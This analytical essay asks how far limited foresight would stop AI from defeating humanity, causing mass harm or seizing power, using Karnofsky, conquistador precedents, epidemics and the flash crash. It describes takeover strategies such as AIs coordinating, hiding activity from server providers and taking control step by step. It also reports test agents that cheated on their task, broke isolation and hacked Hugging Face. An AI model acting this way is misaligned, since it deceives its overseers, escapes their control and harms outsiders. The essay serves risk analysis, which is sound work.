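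Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky uses estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra for the first AI able to do any job that a person can do remotely. He calculates that the computers used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and about 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to use them more efficiently, until there were billions of copies.

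The copies would at first equal only 5 to 10% of the workforce, so people would outnumber them by at least ten to one. The argument therefore depends on the copies becoming much more numerous before people react. The number of copies is also uncertain. If each one needed ten times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumes, there would be a tenth as many. AISI found that Mythos Preview got further in simulated attacks when it could use more computing power per attempt, which suggests a trade-off between how many copies run and how capable each one is.

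People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would hinder the AIs, but thinks they could find human allies to rent servers for them, or hide their activity from the companies that run the servers. He also expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people start fighting quickly once they see a chance to act together and win.

The argument depends most on whether AIs would coordinate with one another. Karnofsky says that if AIs are willing to side with one another against people, spreading them across many companies and governments would not keep them in check. The conflict would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. He still considers it a reasonable objection to many stories about dangerous AI that AIs held by different groups might check each other.

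Karnofsky assumes that willingness and leaves the question of why AIs might turn on people for later. Copies of one system might cooperate easily because they share goals, but systems trained by rival companies might not. Planning together would also be much harder if the AIs couldn't communicate freely without being caught. Karnofsky's argument is a convincing reply to the claim that only a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but it does less to show how likely the conflict is or whether people would have most of the AI on their side.

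### What Cortés and Pizarro can show

Small groups have sometimes defeated much larger ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, discusses three such conquests in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He is interested in whether an AI could gain lasting control of the world after starting with little of the world's power.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He knew very little about the Aztec empire, which had several million people, but his side captured its capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, invited the emperor to a meeting and took him hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, even though his enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did.

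Kokotajlo thinks the invaders' technology was better, but not by enough to explain their success. He suggests they were also somewhat better at strategy and diplomacy, perhaps because they had more experience of conquest. None of them could predict events far ahead, and they often fought among themselves, but they learned quickly and used local conflicts to find allies. He concludes that an AI might take over with a modest lead in similar skills, possibly by advising one group of people against another.

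A reader objected that disease explains the American conquests more than strategy does, and cited books by Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor and his successor, and two of the emperor's surviving sons then fought a civil war. The reader added that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Africans had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas.

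The events in Mexico partly support both sides. Cortés entered the capital and took the emperor hostage before the smallpox epidemic, which suggests he didn't need disease to get that far. But he then had to fight his way out with heavy losses, and he captured the city only after smallpox had struck. Kokotajlo points out that disease played no part in Afonso's success, but Afonso was trying to hold ports rather than whole empires.

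Historians also stress the role of local allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Ross Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest*, argues that these allies were essential and had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, lists disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons as major causes of the Spanish victory. An AI would similarly need people, or other AIs, who expected to gain by helping it.

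Kokotajlo first answered the objection about disease by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew that limit after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed.

He also denies choosing only the successes, saying that the conquistadors had few failed attempts. But some attempts failed disastrously. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and only four reached Mexico alive. Even in Peru, Spanish control was not complete until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. The conquests show that a small force with a limited advantage can sometimes win, especially against a divided enemy, but they are a poor guide to how often it would win or how much of its success would come from intelligence.

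### Friction, detection and defenders with AI

In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz gave the classic reason for doubting clever war plans. He used the word friction for the countless small mishaps, such as bad weather, late messages and tired soldiers, that make simple things difficult. Friction affects both sides, but it does most harm to a plan that needs many steps to go right in order. An AI could correct some mistakes as they appeared, but not if the first one exposed it.

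Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and each step carries an independent 5% chance that the defenders will notice. The whole attack has a 0.95³², or about 19%, chance of going unnoticed. If a more skilful attacker reduces the risk to 1% per step, the chance rises to 72%. But if the plan needs ten such attacks to go unnoticed, even this attacker has only a 4% chance. The need for repeated success is a bigger obstacle to taking control of a country than to doing damage, for which one success may be enough.

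An attacker may also win after the defenders notice, if it finishes before they can respond. AISI says a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" the people monitoring the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's five hours is shorter than a night, so a company whose security staff go home in the evening might discover the attack too late. Haigh advises organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days.

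Defenders can also use AI to search their own systems for weaknesses before an attacker finds them. They can then change those systems, whereas a chess player can't change the board. They may not have to wait long for capable tools. AISI found that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in 2025.

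Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on the contest. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lead of 4 to 7 months lets the leader complete tasks about two or three times as long. That may add little against a defender who mostly needs to fix known weaknesses. But Zero Energy shows that one model generation can succeed every time where another never does. Nobody has published a test in which an AI attacker and an AI defender of similar ability fight over a realistic network for months. Such a test would provide much better evidence than either side of the argument has now.

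How much a limited advantage in foresight would help in a conflict depends on how the two sides' abilities, forces and allies compare, how many separate rounds the conflict has, and whether the attacker could survive losing a round or being noticed. The most common mistake is to assume that two sides are evenly matched because neither can see far ahead.

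## Causing mass harm without controlling its course

To win a conflict, a side has to bring about one particular outcome. But an agent can cause mass harm, meaning death or severe injury for thousands of people or more, without choosing a particular outcome, because many different outcomes count as mass harm.

### Why destroying takes less foresight than steering

If a machine has 20 on-off switches and works only when every switch is in the right position, only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings works. Anyone who flips a switch at random while the machine is running will stop it, even if they have no idea what the switch does. If the machine has stopped because one switch is wrong, flipping a switch at random will repair it only 5% of the time. To put all the switches into a chosen pattern, a person has to know the correct position of every one.

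Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, apply the same reasoning to living bodies and ecosystems. These systems need many parts to work together, so damage to one part can make the whole system fail. They point out that any driver in a crowded city could kill or injure many people today, but could not go out and save as many.

Persson and Savulescu were replying to the philosopher William MacAskill, who is optimistic about the distant future because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. They accept his claim about motives but answer that people also cause harm as a means to something else, as a side effect or by mistake. If there are more ways for things to go badly than well, unplanned effects will usually be bad. MacAskill's observation is about people, so it would offer little reassurance about an AI with other motives.

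The claim that technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but nothing of comparable benefit is too strong, because vaccination eradicated smallpox, which had killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. But eradication came almost two centuries after the first vaccine and needed health workers in many countries, which fits the narrower claim that one person can do harm much faster than good.

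A better objection is that most important systems, unlike the machine with 20 switches, can keep working when parts of them fail. An airliner can land safely after an engine fails, and people recover from most injuries. If a system needs only one of its three parts to work, and each part independently fails 10% of the time, the system fails one time in a thousand. People also repair what breaks. To do greater damage, an agent usually has to overcome more backups and more people trying to help, which takes more foresight.

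### An epidemic that nobody steers

A process can be unpredictable in detail and still have a predictable total. Suppose a new natural disease appears, and early in the outbreak each person who catches it infects 2.5 others on average. People mix at random, nobody catches the disease twice, and nobody changes their behaviour.

Let *z* be the share of the population that eventually catches it. Averaged over the whole population, each person then has 2.5*z* contacts that could infect them. If chance alone decides who has these contacts, the probability of having none is exp(−2.5*z*). The share of people who escape is also 1 − *z*, so

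*z* = 1 − exp(−2.5*z*)

The solution is about 0.89, so in a city of 100,000 people, about 89,000 would catch the disease. Once the outbreak was large, luck would typically change that total by only a few hundred, but nobody could predict which 11,000 or so people would escape infection.

The same equation gives the total for other rates of infection:

| People each case infects at the start | Share eventually infected |
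|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.25 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2.5 | 89% |
| 3 | 94% |

A forecaster who mistakes 2.5 initial infections per case for 3 will be wrong about the share of people eventually infected by five percentage points, but mistaking 1.1 for 1.5 gives an error of 40 points. When people respond to an epidemic, they push the infection rate towards the range where the total is hardest to predict. If they halve their contacts for the whole epidemic, each case at first infects 1.25 others instead of 2.5, and the total falls from 89% to 37%. If they cut contacts by more than 60%, the epidemic dies away, although it may return when they start meeting again. The forecaster therefore has to know how frightened people will be, what their government will do and how long they will put up with it.

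In March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would infect 81% of people in Britain and kill about 510,000 if nobody responded to it, a scenario they considered unlikely. The British government ordered a lockdown a week later, so the estimate was never tested.

The response makes the harm smaller and less predictable, but an epidemic that infects 37% of a population can still kill many people. Uncertainty about the death toll would frustrate somebody who wanted to kill a particular number of people, or particular people, but it doesn't protect the population from an epidemic that nobody controls.

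### Damage that nobody expected

An agent with poor foresight may cause damage that it would have avoided if it had foreseen the result. This counts against the sceptics' argument that poor foresight limits the harm an AI could do.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody fully understands and are tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to step in. He called such accidents normal because they come from the design of the system, even if they are rare. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel made it appear closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply to prevent an accident, and part of the core melted.

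The stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was a faster example. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 share index, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. The group used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

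The program treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But fast automated traders bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another, which raised the volume without bringing in buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program with the 9% rule goes from selling 900 a minute to selling 4,500, even if there are no new buyers.

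The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The fall spread to individual shares, some of which traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The same fund group had once sold as many contracts over more than five hours, using human traders and programs that took account of price and time. It could have done so again, so the damage came from both the market and a badly chosen program.

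*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared the day of the crash with the three days before it and found that the fastest traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. This fits Perrow's theory, because their usual behaviour became part of the crash. The causes are still disputed, and some researchers think the usual link between futures and share prices may also have broken down.

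The flash crash is weak evidence that such accidents lead to mass harm. An automatic five-second pause in trading stopped the fall in the contracts' price, most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Nobody can undo a physical disaster that way. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, although nobody had meant to kill them.

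Perrow's critics point to organisations, such as air traffic control, that run complex and tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. They attribute this to constant training, spare capacity and a habit of reporting small mistakes. If the critics are right, people can prevent many accidents without predicting each one, but only if they know which systems an AI is acting on and have time to prepare.

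Poor foresight mainly hinders an agent that is trying to cause harm, since many of its plans will fail. But an agent with a different goal may fail to foresee the harm its actions will cause, and so have one less reason to stop. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a small example, in which an AI agent with access to a user's computer made changes that left the computer unusable.

The faster an AI acts and the more copies of it are running, the more likely a rare mistake is to happen somewhere. Suppose a million copies each take ten important actions a day, and each action has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of starting a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 1% per day and 97% over a year. A more intelligent AI might foresee more of the dangers, but people might also trust it with more actions and more important systems.

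### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

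The agents acted partly on a false belief. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them had already obtained the answer to their test by cheating, but kept going because they thought the scoring system would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. A better understanding of the test might have prevented much of the harm. The agents also interfered with each other. An earlier burst of activity had disabled one of OpenAI's own internal services, apparently by accident.

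The incident shows that AI agents can harm outsiders without any person telling them to, even when their plan is mistaken and their coordination is imperfect. Many of the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so the incident is not a clear case of a normal accident. These agents foresaw the break-in, but they did not foresee that it would be useless to them.

The incident also does not show that AI can cause mass harm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with its public models. The agents were running with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether their behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

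### How much control each harm needs

Some disasters need only a single failure, while others require an agent to overcome resistance for years.

| Harm | What has to happen | What the agent must do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Local disaster | A failure gets out of control in one place | Nothing |
| Mass death | Damage spreads faster than people can contain it | Usually nothing |
| Extinction | The damage reaches every group of survivors | Continue until no group can recover |
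| Takeover | An AI gains control over the decisions of a country or of humanity | Keep that control against anyone who wants it back |

Extinction is much harder to cause than mass death because people are numerous and live almost everywhere. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive. If the survivors lived in 1,000 isolated communities, each with an independent 1% chance of lasting, the chance that every community died out would be about 1 in 23,000. Extinction would be more likely than not only if each community's chance of lasting were below about 0.07%. An agent that wanted to kill the remaining survivors would have to predict where they would hide and how they would adapt.

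According to The Sociable, a May 2025 study by the think tank RAND examined three scenarios and also found AI unlikely, for the time being, to wipe out humanity on its own. RAND thought AI could still cause considerable devastation if somebody programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist also argues that causing extinction would not be easy. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the study's judgement of AI's abilities is out of date, but reaching every survivor would be as difficult as before.

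The calculation assumes that the communities' fates are independent. Something that made the whole planet uninhabitable would reach every survivor without anyone having to find them. An agent could in principle cause extinction this way without controlling the process after starting it, or even by accident. Limits on foresight would not prevent this, and whether such a process is possible depends on physics and biology.

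Takeover is different because it can succeed even if people survive, as long as they obey or cannot resist. The hard part is keeping power. Persson and Savulescu observe that a good life needs constant upkeep, whereas a death needs none. Power also needs upkeep, because a ruler depends on communications, supplies and the cooperation of many people or machines, and opponents can disrupt any of them. An AI in power would have to protect all of these, so the same asymmetry that makes a society easy to damage also makes it hard to rule.

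### Whether an agent could proceed step by step

A capable agent might not need to foresee a whole takeover. It could gain a little power, see what happened and correct its course.

Whether this works depends largely on what happens when a step fails. Suppose a takeover has 20 stages, and each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability *p*. After a failure, there is a chance *f* that people stop the agent for good. Otherwise it can try again as often as it likes. It eventually gets through a stage with probability

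*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *p* is 90%, the chance of getting through all 20 stages is:

| Chance that a failure ends the plan | Chance of completing all 20 stages |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 10% | 80% |

The agent is equally good at each attempt in all three rows, so the results differ only because people respond differently to its failures. If people grow more suspicious after every attempt, *f* rises and the later stages become harder, but *f* may stay low if they never learn that an attempt took place.

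The step-by-step view is also used to reply to RAND. In a comment under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a defender of that reply argues that an AI that already controlled humanity could easily kill everyone, and that there would be "no hurry" because it would probably keep control for good. This answers the objection that survivors are hard to reach, since an AI in control could take centuries to find them. But on this route the AI must first take over, which is the step that needs the most control.

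The comment also assumes that control would last. If an AI had a 10% chance of losing power every year, its chance of still being in charge after 50 years would be about 0.5%. If the risk started at 10% but halved every year, its chance of never losing power would be about 81%. A falling risk is plausible, because a ruler can watch its opponents, disarm them and make its surroundings more predictable. An AI would therefore be most exposed partway through taking control, when people had noticed it and could still stop it.

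Today's systems seem to be some way from this. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at planning independently over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Of these, only long-term planning depends mainly on foresight, so an AI could become considerably more dangerous by improving at the other abilities. The July break-in, in which agents got past OpenAI's controls and reached another company's systems, suggests that some of these abilities are improving quickly.

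How far limited foresight protects people from a particular harm depends on whether the damage would continue without the agent's help, whether it would have to reach everyone, and whether the agent would have to hold on to power afterwards. The most common mistake is to assume that a good reason to think an AI could not rule the world is also a reason to think it could not kill thousands of people.
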